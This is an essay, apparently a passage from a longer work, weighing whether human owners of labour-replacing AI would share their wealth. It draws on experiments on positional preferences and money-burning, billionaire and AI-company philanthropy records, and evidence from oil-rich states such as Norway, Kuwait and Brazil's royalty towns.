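A dictator who gives nothing may simply want the money. Someone who cares about relative standing has another reason to refuse, even when the gift would cost them nothing. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things such as top jobs and secluded houses, which growth cannot supply to everybody. The economist Robert Frank tied the idea more closely to comparison. His *Are Positional Externalities Different?* offers readers a choice between two worlds. In the first, they can afford a house 10% larger and 10% more restaurant meals, but other people earn more than they do. In the second, they have slightly less but earn more than other people. Under standard economic theory, the first world is the only correct choice, because satisfaction depends on how much a person consumes. Anyone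 who picks the second would give up about a tenth of their income to be ahead of others.

A person who cares about relative standing is worse off when someone else gains. In the abundance argument's terms, *R*, the value of the resources given away, may be close to zero while *K*, every other disadvantage of giving, is not.

### A free gain for a stranger

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, ran the cleanest test of this. Students in Berkeley and Barcelona chose between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger, who had no say. The payments were in laboratory money, with 100 units worth $1 in Berkeley and about 70 cents in Barcelona.

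| If the chooser refuses to help | If the chooser helps | Share who refused |
|---|---|---|
| 400 each | Chooser 400, stranger 750 | 31% |
| 400 each | Chooser 375, stranger 750 | 52% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley |
| Chooser 600, stranger 300 | Chooser 500, stranger 700 | 67% |
| Chooser 700, stranger 200 | 600 each | 27% |

In the first row, helping was free, and eight of the 26 choosers still refused. With so few people, the true proportion could be anywhere from about one in six to one in two. In the second row, each dollar given cost about seven cents, far less than for any gift in Andreoni and Miller's experiment, and half the choosers refused. Some of those who refused may only have wanted the extra 25 units.

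In the last two rows, the chooser could give up 100 units to provide the stranger with 400. When this would leave the two level, 73% helped, but only 33% did when it would put the chooser behind. These results are more encouraging for the abundance argument, because a controller who gives everyone a moon does not fall behind anybody.

Charness and Rabin describe these motives with a weight, *c*, that the chooser puts on the other person's payoff:

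satisfaction = *c* × other's payoff + (1 − *c*) × own payoff

The weight *c* can depend on who is ahead. For people who dislike inequality, it is negative when they are behind and positive when they are ahead, while for competitive people it is negative in both positions. The free gain in the first row would have put the chooser behind, so people with either outlook would have refused it. A controller who disliked inequality would be glad to share, because he would be far ahead. A competitive controller would refuse even if sharing were free, and growth would not change his mind. So 31% is probably too high an estimate of how many people would refuse in order to stay ahead.

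The rest of the data suggest that competitive people are a minority. When Charness and Rabin fitted the formula to their two-player games, choosers put great weight on the other person's payoff when they were ahead and almost none when they were behind. In the two-player dictator games, competitive preferences could account for 60% of choices, plain selfishness for 68%, and a wish to make everyone better off, especially whoever had least, for 97%.

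Charness and Rabin also ran versions in which the other player moved first. In one, that player could take 750 and leave the chooser with nothing, or let the chooser decide. After this favour, only 6% of choosers refused to raise the first player's payoff at no cost to themselves. In two others, the chooser was ahead and could bring the first player level at no cost, and about a third refused. But the first player had just turned down an outcome that would have paid the chooser more than twice as much, so those refusals could be revenge as easily as a wish to stay ahead.

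### Paying to make others poorer

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, tested a harsher form of rivalry than refusing a stranger a free gift. They ran 29 sessions of four people each at Warwick University. The subjects first won money by betting. The two whose surnames came first in the alphabet could bet more in each round and also received a gift, so they ended up with about £11 on average, while the others had about £6. Everyone could then anonymously pay between 2 and 25 pence to "burn" each pound of someone else's money, though nobody could gain any money by doing so.

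Even so, 62.5% of the subjects burned some of the others' money, and the average person lost nearly half of their earnings to burning. The price had no clear effect on how many people did this. At 25 pence, subjects spent about 15% of their own earnings to make others poorer.

Most burners took the most from whoever had the most, which fits both envy and a dislike of inequality. That pattern would give a controller no reason to withhold anything from people much poorer than him. But richer subjects burned about as much as poorer ones, and about 15% of the favoured subjects who burned took at least as much from the two poorer players as from the other favoured one. Fear may explain some of this. One favoured subject wrote, "I knew I was going to be fried by the other players", and said he had fried them first.

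Zizzo removed most of that motive in a follow-up, *Fear the evil eye*, by carrying out only one randomly chosen subject's decision. A subject whose decision counted could not lose anything to the others, much like a controller. Almost half the subjects still burned money, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings.

The poorer subjects in the Warwick experiment also cared how the richer ones had got their money, destroying much more of what came from the arbitrary advantage than of what came from betting. The owners of AI may face similar resentment. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a July 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to a future in which everyone is rich but their shares of the galaxies depend forever on who happened to be wealthy when AGI arrived. A controller who expected others to see his fortune this way might hesitate to give them anything they could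 use against him, even if he didn't want them to be poor.

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove envy and fairness as motives for harming others. They paid 40 students at Tilburg University to rate magazine advertisements, and after each round let them destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's pay. Students neither gained nor lost money by doing so, and before knowing the workload, each could expect to earn as much as the partner. When partners could see exactly what had happened, students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. When the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, so that partners could rarely be sure who was responsible, the figure rose to 39.4%.

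Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the difference to fear of retaliation. In both versions, destruction jumped in the final round, when the partner could no longer respond. They attribute the destruction itself to pleasure in being nasty, but concede that some students may have wanted to get ahead of their partners or expected their partners to attack first. A student's own pay had no clear effect on how much he destroyed, which is some evidence against rank as the explanation.

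People also seem more willing to harm others when they have an excuse. In a one-shot game in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009), players could pay to destroy someone else's money, and more of them did so when chance might have destroyed it anyway. A controller could find plenty of similar excuses, since people may be poor for many reasons besides his decisions.

These experiments are evidence that people sometimes harm others even when they gain no money by it. They are weaker evidence about a controller who is already far ahead, because the favoured subjects at Warwick had less than twice as much as the rest, and a few pounds could change who was richest.

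### Rank or income

Surveys can cover larger sums. In a study published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between, for example, earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% preferred the lower income that put them ahead of others.

*Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes several later surveys. In 2005, Solnick and Hemenway found no significant effect of income on how much people cared about rank. They also found that health and safety were among the areas where people cared least about being ahead of others. In the 1998 study, attractiveness and intelligence were among the areas where people cared most. A controller with ordinary tastes might therefore lose little satisfaction by curing everyone's diseases, but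 might be more reluctant to share technology that made everyone as intelligent as he was.

*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* disputes the main finding. It reports new surveys and evidence from actual choices, and concludes that people care about real income, not relative income. People who move from a poor country to a rich one often accept a lower place in society for better pay. Hypothetical answers can also mislead. When Charness and Rabin asked students how they would behave in imaginary games, some answers suggested a stronger dislike of inequality than students showed when they played for money. The 48% is better evidence that many people think about rank than of how much they would pay for it.

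### Staying ahead while giving

A controller can be generous and still keep his rank. If he owns a million galaxies and gives each person a moon, nobody comes close to overtaking him. Whether this satisfies him depends on how he measures his lead.

Suppose a man has $1 quintillion and eight billion other people have $1,000 each. He gives each of them $1 million, which takes 0.8% of his fortune. The table shows, by three measures, how much of his lead he loses and how much he would lose if he were a thousand times richer.

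| How he measures his lead | Loss with $1 quintillion | Loss with $1,000 quintillion |
|---|---|---|
| Being the richest | None | None |
| How many more dollars he has than others | 0.8% | 0.0008% |
| How many times richer he is than others | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Greater wealth makes the gift harmless to a controller who measures his lead in dollars, but it doesn't help one who cares how many times richer he is than everyone else. A controller with $1 quintillion was a quadrillion times richer before the gift and is only about a trillion times richer afterwards. Few people would probably mind, but no experiment has tested anyone with a lead of that size. The limited evidence suggests that people want a much smaller lead. The University of Vermont summed up a later survey by Solnick as "just ahead of the Joneses".

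People tend to compare themselves with their neighbours, though, so a controller may compare himself mostly with other powerful people. If a thousand people share control and one of them gives away a tenth of his galaxies, he may fall behind colleagues who give nothing, even though he remains far above the recipients. As with rival states, the problem would disappear if they all agreed to give the same proportion.

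Putting sharing to a vote may not make it more likely. *The Behavioral Tradeoff between Efficiency and Equity when a Majority Rules* describes experiments in which people voted on a change that made some of them better off and nobody worse off. Nearly half of those who would neither gain nor lose voted against it. Nautilus' *Envy at the Ballot Box* (2026) describes experiments at Linköping University in Sweden which suggest that people are more likely to act out of envy when voting than when deciding alone. Forethought's model implies that a group can be more generous than any of its members, because each person's contribution brings in everyone else's. That advantage shrinks if the members start to resent what outsiders would receive.

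### Winning status by giving

Generosity can also raise a person's standing, in which case *K* is negative and sharing becomes attractive even to someone who cares nothing for the recipients. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander recalls St Veronica, who according to legend gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face on the way to his crucifixion. She has a feast day, churches and many paintings, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. He expects people who have settled the universe to study the present generation just as closely and to honour those who helped bring about shared prosperity.

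A controller who wanted that kind of honour would have a strong reason to be generous, and could earn it with a tiny part of his wealth. But Alexander also points out that Pontius Pilate is immortal "of a sort", so a controller who only wants to be remembered has no need to be kind. The wish for honour encourages giving only if the controller values the opinion of an audience that admires giving. He might care only about the opinion of his own circle, which might admire a temple or a conquest more. He could also build an AI audience that admired whatever he did.

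The wish for honour also affects the form of the gift. A spectacular donation attracts more praise than the fiftieth annual payment of a basic income, and people tend to thank a benefactor more for a favour than for something they are legally owed. A controller who gives to earn gratitude may therefore prefer to keep the gift discretionary.

### Wanting others to go without

Some positional wants conflict with sharing no matter how large the controller's lead is. Imas and Madarász (2024), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, found that people would pay more for a good when the experimenters explicitly barred more people from getting it. In auctions, barring some people at random led the remaining bidders to offer substantially more. This raised expected revenue by more than letting in extra bidders did, even though extra competition normally pushes prices up. Imas and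 Madarász think the same motive helps explain why some people oppose redistribution.

A controller with this motive could still share if he wanted only the best things to himself. For example, if more resources buy a longer life, a controller who wanted to outlive everyone could give away vast resources and still do so. But if he enjoyed being healthy partly because other people were ill, universal medicine would take away some of that enjoyment, and making medicine cheaper would not change that.

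Wanting others to be dependent has a different effect. A controller who liked people to need him might house and feed everyone generously for as long as he lived, since starving people cannot admire or obey him. But he would refuse to give them property of their own, because a person who owns a moon outright no longer has to ask him for anything.

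## What today's richest people give

Many billionaires could give away large sums without changing how they live, so their giving is a rough test of the argument that abundance would make people likely to share. It is a better test than the games Dutch millionaires played in the laboratory, because the billionaires' money is their own and they have decades to decide whether to give it away.

Forbes estimates every year how much the 400 richest Americans have given away over their lives. By 2026 the total was at least $366 billion, or 4.4% of their wealth, according to *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva*, an article in Forbes' Bosnian edition. Nearly 80% of the 400 had given less than 5%, and more than 40% had given less than 1%. Forbes thinks as many as 45 of them had given nothing or almost nothing. By contrast, the investor George Soros had given away 74% of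 his fortune, or $24.2 billion, and kept $8.6 billion.

These percentages depend on what counts as a gift. Forbes divides a person's lifetime giving by the sum of that giving and his present wealth. It counts only money that has gone out to charitable causes, not promises or money still held by a foundation. *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) credits Soros with committing $32 billion, about $8 billion more than Forbes counts. Foundations also publish their accounts a year or two late, and some billionaires decline to answer questions, so the true figure is probably somewhat above 4.4%.

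Counting only what people have given so far also makes those who plan to leave their money to charity look stingy until they die. Warren Buffett, for example, has promised more than 99% of his fortune but has given 33.5% to date.

### Promises and foundations

Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started the Giving Pledge in 2010. It asks billionaires to promise at least half their wealth to charity, but there is no penalty for breaking the promise. Soros never signed the pledge. Only 13% of American billionaires have done so, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025).

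*The Giving Pledge at 15*, the most detailed study of the signatories, found that most were far richer than when they signed. It was published by the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that wants higher taxes on wealth and so had a reason to look for failure. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute counted only one set of living signatories from 2010 who had kept the promise. Another Fortune article (2025) reported that about a quarter of all signatories had given less than $1 million in known gifts over ten years, but added that many give quietly through their own foundations.

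Almost 80% of what the original signatories gave went to their foundations, so at most about a fifth can have gone directly to operating charities, such as those that run clinics or hand out food. Some foundations pass the money on quickly, but the law requires them to distribute only about 5% a year, and the donor keeps control of the rest in the meantime.

Elon Musk's foundation gave away almost $400 million in 2025, down from $474 million the year before, according to JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026). More than three-quarters of that went to another non-profit that Musk had founded, which runs a school in Texas. The foundation's assets grew to about $16 billion, so it gave away about 2.5% of them. That doesn't prove it broke the 5% payout rule, because a foundation can make up a shortfall the following year.

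### Whether richer people give a larger share

If selfish wants are satisfied sooner than generous ones, the share that people give should rise as they get richer. Among the 400 richest Americans it has lately fallen, from 5% in 2024 to 4.6% in 2025 and 4.4% in 2026. In 2026 their wealth grew by $1.4 trillion, or 21%, while their lifetime giving grew by $47 billion, or about 15%. The new giving was roughly 3% of the new wealth. The proportion who had given less than 5% also rose, from two-thirds in a report by ThinkAdvisor (2023) to three-quarters by 2025, according to Graphic Online.

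In the earlier model, these people would fall between the linear controller, whose gift stays the same size, and the logarithmic one, who always gives the same share. Nothing in the figures suggests a controller whose wants saturate. But a few years of soaring share prices are a short test, because a fortune can double before its owner has decided what to do with it. The 400 people on the list also change from year to year.

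IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune* reports that 17 of America's 25 biggest donors have given away more than a tenth of their wealth, but that Buffett is the only one of the 12 richest Americans to have done so. The comparison is flawed because giving makes people poorer. Soros would have almost four times as much money today if he had kept everything he gave. The figures therefore can't show that getting richer makes people less generous, but they give no sign that it makes them more generous either.

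How much the richest people give varies much more between individuals than it does with wealth. MacKenzie Scott, who received Amazon shares in her divorce from Jeff Bezos, gave about $7 billion in 2025, more than a third of that year's $19.2 billion in American "megagifts" (Lake 2026, *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*). By Forbes' count, that was also more than Bezos, Musk, Larry Page or Larry Ellison had given in his lifetime. Nineteenth-century industrialists differed in the same way. According to the New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie gave away most of his money, about $350 million, while the railway owner Cornelius Vanderbilt gave little beyond the $1 million that founded Vanderbilt University.

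### The price of ending extreme poverty

A low rate of giving means more because there is something cheap and obviously good that the money could buy. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of ending most extreme poverty by giving cash to the poor.

Governments don't know exactly what every household consumes, so they can't just top up each poor one to the poverty line and spend nothing on anyone else. They have to guess who is poor from what they can observe. As a result, some money goes to people who don't need it, and some poor households get more than they need to reach the line. Sahoo and colleagues used household surveys from 23 countries, home to half the world's poor, to look for the cheapest way to reduce the poverty rate with only the information a real programme would have.

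A targeted programme to cut the poverty rate in those countries from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year. That is 5.5 times the amount by which it would reduce the poverty gap, which is the total by which poor people fall short of the poverty line. A government with perfect information could therefore achieve the same result for about $31 billion. Giving everyone the same basic income instead would cost roughly $900 billion. Extending the targeted programme to the whole world would cost about 0.3% of world output, or $318 billion a year according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Giving What We Can has a similar figure of $258 billion.

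The estimate extrapolates from 23 countries to all the others, and it leaves 1% of people in extreme poverty. It also uses a poverty line of $2.15 a day, which the World Bank has since raised to $3, as 1001rss' *The low, low cost of ending extreme poverty* points out. A programme that met the new line would cost more. Paul Niehaus, an economist who co-wrote the study, calls the transfers an "enormous logistical undertaking", though he doesn't think they are impossibly hard. War or a hostile government can also keep the money from arriving. The cost recurs every year, at least until recipients can earn enough to do without the transfers.

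Even so, the $318 billion cost is only about 4% of the roughly $8 trillion that the 400 richest Americans have, and less than a quarter of what they gained in the latest year. Brookings, a think tank, puts the cost at 14% of what the world's billionaires gained in 2025. The 400 could pay for the programme out of a 5% return on their wealth without getting any poorer.

Americans of all incomes gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fore (2026), in *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard’*, which is nearly twice the cost of the programme. Most of that plainly went to something else, and the biggest donors also choose causes that mean something to them. In its list of those donors, Infobae's *Quiénes son los mayores filántropos de Estados Unidos* (2026) describes Sergey Brin of Google paying for research on Parkinson's disease, which his mother had, and Mark Zuckerberg and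 Priscilla Chan concentrating on biology done with AI. Some of this work may do more good than cash would. Still, a controller could be as generous as Brin and leave most of the world's poor exactly where they were. (Bernard Arnault's gifts to Notre-Dame raise the same doubt.)

In 2025 the United States closed USAID, which had run most of its foreign aid, and several European governments also cut theirs. Most published death tolls from these cuts are projections. Researchers estimate how many lives the aid used to save, then calculate how many people will die if nobody replaces it. These projections can turn out too high if other donors step in or if officials restore the most useful programmes first. Counting actual deaths takes much longer because many of the affected countries register few of them. The United States was getting richer when it made the cuts, so the reason was not that it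 could no longer afford the aid.

### What the owners of AI have promised and paid

Owners of AI companies have made some of the largest charitable pledges on record, but have so far given a small part of what they pledged.

| Who | What they have promised | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion with no deadline, and $1 billion within a year of March 2026 | Paid $41 million in 2025 and several hundred million dollars in 2026 |
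| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion | Had not settled when to give or to whom |
| Anthropic, the company | 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion | Planned a fund that it would own |
| Elon Musk | Most of his wealth, in the Giving Pledge | Given 0.06% of it by Forbes' count |
| Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | Their stake in Anthropic | Transferred it to a non-profit in 2025 |

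The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held shares and rights to shares in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This made it the richest charity in the United States. That year it gave about $1 in grants for every $4,000 it owned. In 2024 it gave even less, $7.6 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

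The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since grown quickly. In eight months of 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million of that, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on The New York Times. The full $1 billion is only 0.6% of the foundation's holdings. Those holdings are a stake in a single company, though, and selling much of it would take time and might weaken the foundation's control. The accountant Brian Mittendorf told WTOP News that the grants are only half the question, because the foundation is also supposed to make sure that OpenAI's products serve humanity.

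Much of the money is also meant to prepare society for AI. The OpenAI Foundation's programmes cover disease research, protection against biological threats, and the effects of AI on jobs and children. In October 2026 it announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits, including arts groups and local newspapers, to explore how AI might help their communities (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). These may be good causes, but funding them is very different from giving everybody a share of the proceeds.

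Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put the founders' pledge at $112 billion based on that valuation. Many employees are also expected to give, but they cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so it is too early to say they are holding back.

The founders' promise is voluntary and revocable. 世界新聞網's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, an article in a Chinese-language American newspaper, reports that a special class of share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes. Each can give away 98% of his or her ordinary shares and still help decide how to cast those votes, whereas a founder elsewhere may keep shares for fear of losing control of the company. In the notation of the abundance argument, this removes a large part of *K*. Whether and how fast they give will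 therefore be an unusually clear test of goodwill, but much weaker evidence of whether rich people will give up control.

The company's own fund is even less constrained. Anthropic plans to set it up as a wholly owned company, and The New Indian Express notes that such a fund, unlike a foundation, does not have to pay out a minimum each year or publish tax returns. Anthropic says it will report on what the fund does, and that the fund might give money directly to people whose jobs AI has affected. In Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, said he was hopeful but would not get "too excited" before he saw evidence.

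Several people who own AI wealth support a universal basic income, and Trammell and Ho list Musk and the investor Vinod Khosla among them. OpenAI has proposed a similar scheme, a national wealth fund. In these schemes a government raises the money and pays it out, so endorsing one does not commit a person to giving anything. When Anthropic announced its fund, Musk replied, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public." He has also called philanthropy "very hard".

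He has a point about the difficulty. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing for donations from AI companies. One obstacle was that recipients need mobile phones to receive the money, so the charity had to arrange a supply at about $15 each. But a charity can solve that problem, so it doesn't explain why someone has given less than a thousandth of his fortune.

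### Four hundred owners or one

A pessimist can read this record as refuting the abundance argument. The richest people alive could end most extreme poverty with a fraction of one year's gains, and they have not done it. Fear of losing their own comfort cannot be the reason. If goodwill towards strangers were as common and as easily triggered as the argument requires, somebody would already have paid to do it.

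None of these people could pay $318 billion a year alone. Funding that from a 5% return would take about $6.4 trillion, which is most of what all 400 of them own. Buffett's $144 billion would bring in about $7 billion a year, roughly 2% of the cost. Each donor can also hope that governments or other billionaires will act, and some may be willing to pay if everyone else does, as Milton Friedman suggested. A single controller would have neither excuse, because they could choose to cover the whole cost themselves.

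This defence is only partly convincing. Acts Social reports a calculation by CEGA, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that more than a hundred people could each end extreme poverty in an entire country with the earnings on their assets. None of them would need anyone else's cooperation to pay for this. A controller would also be free of the pressures that now make some rich people give, including taxes, newspaper rankings of generosity, and friends who have signed the Pledge.

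The optimistic reading depends on growth. Anthropic says that about a fifth of its shares will go to the public good in one way or another, which is $300 billion at the price of its first sale. Spent all at once, that would pay for less than a year of the anti-poverty programme. Invested at 5%, it would pay for a twentieth of the programme indefinitely. The shares would have to become about 21 times as valuable to cover the whole cost this way, which would make Anthropic worth about $32 trillion. That is far less than the many thousandfold growth the abundance argument depends on. If the donors then kept their promises and chose this cause, they could fund the whole programme, something all the world's billionaires together have not done.

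With enough growth, even a stingy person could give enough for everyone. Suppose one controller owned all the world's wealth, about $500 trillion today, and everyone was to get $31,250. If he gave 4.4% of it, like the 400 as a group, his wealth would have to grow about elevenfold. If he gave 0.06%, like Musk, it would have to grow about 830-fold, which is six more doublings than at 4.4%. If he gave practically nothing, like 45 of the 400, no amount of growth would be enough. Those 45 are about one in nine of the list, a smaller proportion than the 36% of dictators who kept everything in the laboratory, and some of them may yet give or leave their money to charity. Even if they never do, the rest of the 400 can still give, whereas nobody could make up for a sole controller who gave nothing.

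## Governments that live on resource income

Unlike a billionaire, a government is supposed to look after its population. Rentier states can fund themselves from oil, gas or minerals even if their people produce very little.

A government that sells oil needs some engineers and guards for its wells, but it does not need a large workforce to tax. As Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) explain in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, it has less reason to tax its citizens, and untaxed citizens have less reason to hold it to account. It can also use the oil money to buy their support. A controller of labour-replacing AI would be in much the same position, with income from data centres instead of oil wells.

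### Four places with oil money

| Place | Income per head | What citizens receive | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | About $88,000, not counting oil | Public services, partly paid for by an oil fund | Parliament |
| Alaska | Near the American average | An equal cash dividend every year, usually $1,000 to $2,000 | The legislature and governor |
| Kuwait | Similar to southern Europe | Government jobs, free healthcare and schooling, cheap fuel | The emir, who suspended parliament in 2024 |
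| Equatorial Guinea | Moderate on paper, though many people are poor | Very little | Teodoro Obiang, who took power in 1979, and his family |

Norway saves its oil money in a fund that held 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Habertürk's *Norveç Varlık Fonu 30 milyar dolar kaybetti* (2026) converts this to about $2.35 trillion, or roughly $420,000 for each of 5.6 million Norwegians. A fiscal rule, described in Oil & Gas 360's *Norway to boost spending from Its $2 trillion oil fund* (2025), limits average spending from the fund to its expected real return, so the fund should last. The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* puts this year's spending from the fund at 579 billion kroner, or about $11,000 a person.

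But Norway is only partly a rentier state. The fund covers 26.8% of public spending, according to the Norwegian Government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*, and the government must raise nearly all the rest from an economy in which people work. Norway also had capable institutions before it had oil. Bhavnani and colleagues cite the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued that these institutions kept officials from rushing to spend the money or fighting over it. So although Norway is good evidence that a democracy can share a windfall well, it is weak evidence about what a controller who has escaped democracy would do.

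Alaska is a closer parallel to giving everyone a share of a machine economy's profits. It invests part of its oil revenue and has paid nearly every resident an equal dividend each year since 1982. A formula in state law set the amount until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend has to compete with other spending in each budget, whatever the formula says. In 2018, Alaskans elected a governor who had promised larger dividends. People who depended on a controller would be exposed to the same kind of cut but couldn't respond by voting.

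Oil gave Equatorial Guinea one of the highest average incomes in Africa within about a decade of the first large discoveries in the 1990s. The country had fewer than two million people, and its government could have afforded a decent minimum standard of living for all of them. In 2017 a Paris court convicted the president's son, who was also vice-president, of laundering money embezzled from the state. President Obiang took power by overthrowing his uncle, so fear of being overthrown may explain some of the hoarding, but it does not explain his son's spending on luxuries such as sports cars.

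### Who counts as a citizen

Kuwait seems more encouraging, because its citizens do little of the work that produces its income and the state keeps most of them comfortable anyway. In January 2011, the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then about $3,500, and more than a year of free basic food. The gift officially marked two national anniversaries, but it also came days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president.

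Foreigners, who are about two-thirds of Kuwait's residents, did not qualify. In Qatar they outnumber citizens several times. They build the towers, clean the houses and staff most private businesses, and their right to stay generally depends on a sponsoring employer. Many come because they can earn more than at home, but hardly any will ever become citizens or share in the oil money.

Usefulness is therefore a poor guide to who gets a share of resource income in the Gulf. The states need migrants' labour and give them wages, while they support citizens whose labour they need much less. Migrants are useful as a group, but each has little power because an employer can replace one with another. This mildly supports the abundance argument, since it suggests that people can lose their economic value and still keep their benefits, as long as the ruler regards them as his own people.

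The ruler also decides who receives the money. Since 2024, Kuwait has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people. In the earlier formula for the cost of sharing, *s* = (*N* × *a*) / *T*, a ruler can lower *s* by waiting for *T*, the total, to grow or by cutting *N*, the number of recipients. Giving all of Kuwait's residents what its citizens get would roughly triple the cost. Less than two doublings of wealth would make up for that, so with growth on the scale assumed in the abundance argument, rulers could soon no longer use expense as an excuse. Growth would not remove the fear of being outnumbered, which is a reason to deny foreigners citizenship but not a pension.

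### The missing money in Brazil

Comparing Norway with Equatorial Guinea cannot isolate the effect of oil because the countries differ in so many other ways. *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compares municipalities within Brazil. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, pays royalties on its output, and part of the money goes to the municipalities that "face" each offshore field. Officials identify these municipalities by extending municipal boundaries out to sea and measuring how much of the field lies between the lines.

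This rule distributes money among towns almost at random. Mayors can't control where the oil is, and they are too weak to influence where Petrobras drills. The rigs are many miles offshore and are supplied by ship and helicopter from a handful of large ports, so most towns that receive royalties get no oil jobs or new businesses. Caselli and Michaels confirmed that offshore production had little or no effect on the rest of the local economy. They also found that in 1970, before nearly all the offshore discoveries, the places that would later have oil had about the same literacy, schooling and housing as other coastal places, though slightly lower output per head, after allowing for geography.

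The study compared 31 coastal areas that had only offshore oil with 156 that had no oil, and used oil output to predict each area's revenue. This made it possible to estimate what happened to an extra real (Brazil's currency) when it came from oil rather than from local taxes or a mayor's skill at winning grants.

| Purpose | Reported spending from each extra real | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and urban development | 18 centavos | More rubbish collection, no clear gain in housing, and more people in slums |
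| Education | 14 centavos | Three more teachers and two more classrooms per million reais, five years later |
| Transport | 13 centavos | If anything, fewer paved roads |
| Health | 10 centavos | No clear change in hospitals or clinics |
| Payments to households | 5 centavos | No sign of higher welfare payments |

Even the gains in education disappeared when Caselli and Michaels looked at changes over time instead of levels. Average household income did not detectably rise. Income among the poorest fifth of households rose by about 10 centavos for every extra real per person, whereas handing the money out equally would have raised it by a full real.

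They think officials stole much of the rest or used it to buy votes. In 2008, investigators accused senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest oil producer, of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. Voters were badly placed to object because they didn't know how much oil money there was. In a 2004 survey in Campos, 66% of respondents underestimated the town's monthly oil income.

The sample is small, and two areas with very high output account for much of the evidence. When Caselli and Michaels left both out, the estimates changed little but became far less precise. But other researchers have found a similar pattern. Monteiro and Ferraz (2010) found that royalties greatly increased the number of municipal employees without significantly improving education or health provision. Katovich, in *Winning and Losing the Resource Lottery*, found that towns whose discoveries paid off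 collected and spent more but failed to improve public goods. Agência Pública's *Towns awash with oil royalties are still among the poorest in Brazil* (2025) reported that in some oil towns one person in four still lives below the poverty line.

The political effect of royalties seems to depend on the quality of local government. Bhavnani and colleagues studied about 950 municipalities and found that royalties helped sitting politicians win re-election, particularly where institutions were weak. In those places, the politicians hired more people and spent more on administration and on their own campaigns. Courts, legislatures and auditors that work well are more likely to catch a mayor who tries this.

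Theft on this scale weakens the abundance argument less than one might expect. If nine-tenths of a gift is stolen, the giver has to send ten times as much, which the giver could cover if their wealth doubled a little over three more times. A controller might also use AI to pay people directly, bypassing the officials. The mayors were also nowhere near rich enough to have run out of things to buy. The Brazilian results are stronger evidence against the idea that a government with spare money will turn it into services just because it says it is doing so.

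### Oil and dictatorship

If voters can force a government to share, it matters whether resource income helps rulers avoid answering to them. The political scientist Michael Ross has long argued that it does. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), he finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this view in 2011. Countries with a lot of oil may be undemocratic for some older reason, or their form of government may affect how much oil they produce. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using records going back as far as 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they found only eight in which more resource income seemed to go with less democracy. In 19 it seemed to go with more democracy, and in the other 26 there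 was no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and gave two replies. First, most oil states did become more democratic, but other states did so much faster, so oil may have held the first group back. Second, for most of those two centuries, foreign companies took most of the profit, not governments. In the 1960s and 1970s, oil states seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts, which by one estimate raised governments' share of the profits from 50% to 98%.

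From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as countries with at least $500 of oil income per person. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that the change in who received the oil money was the cause, though the timing fits. If it was, then who collects the AI industry's profits would matter more than the industry's size.

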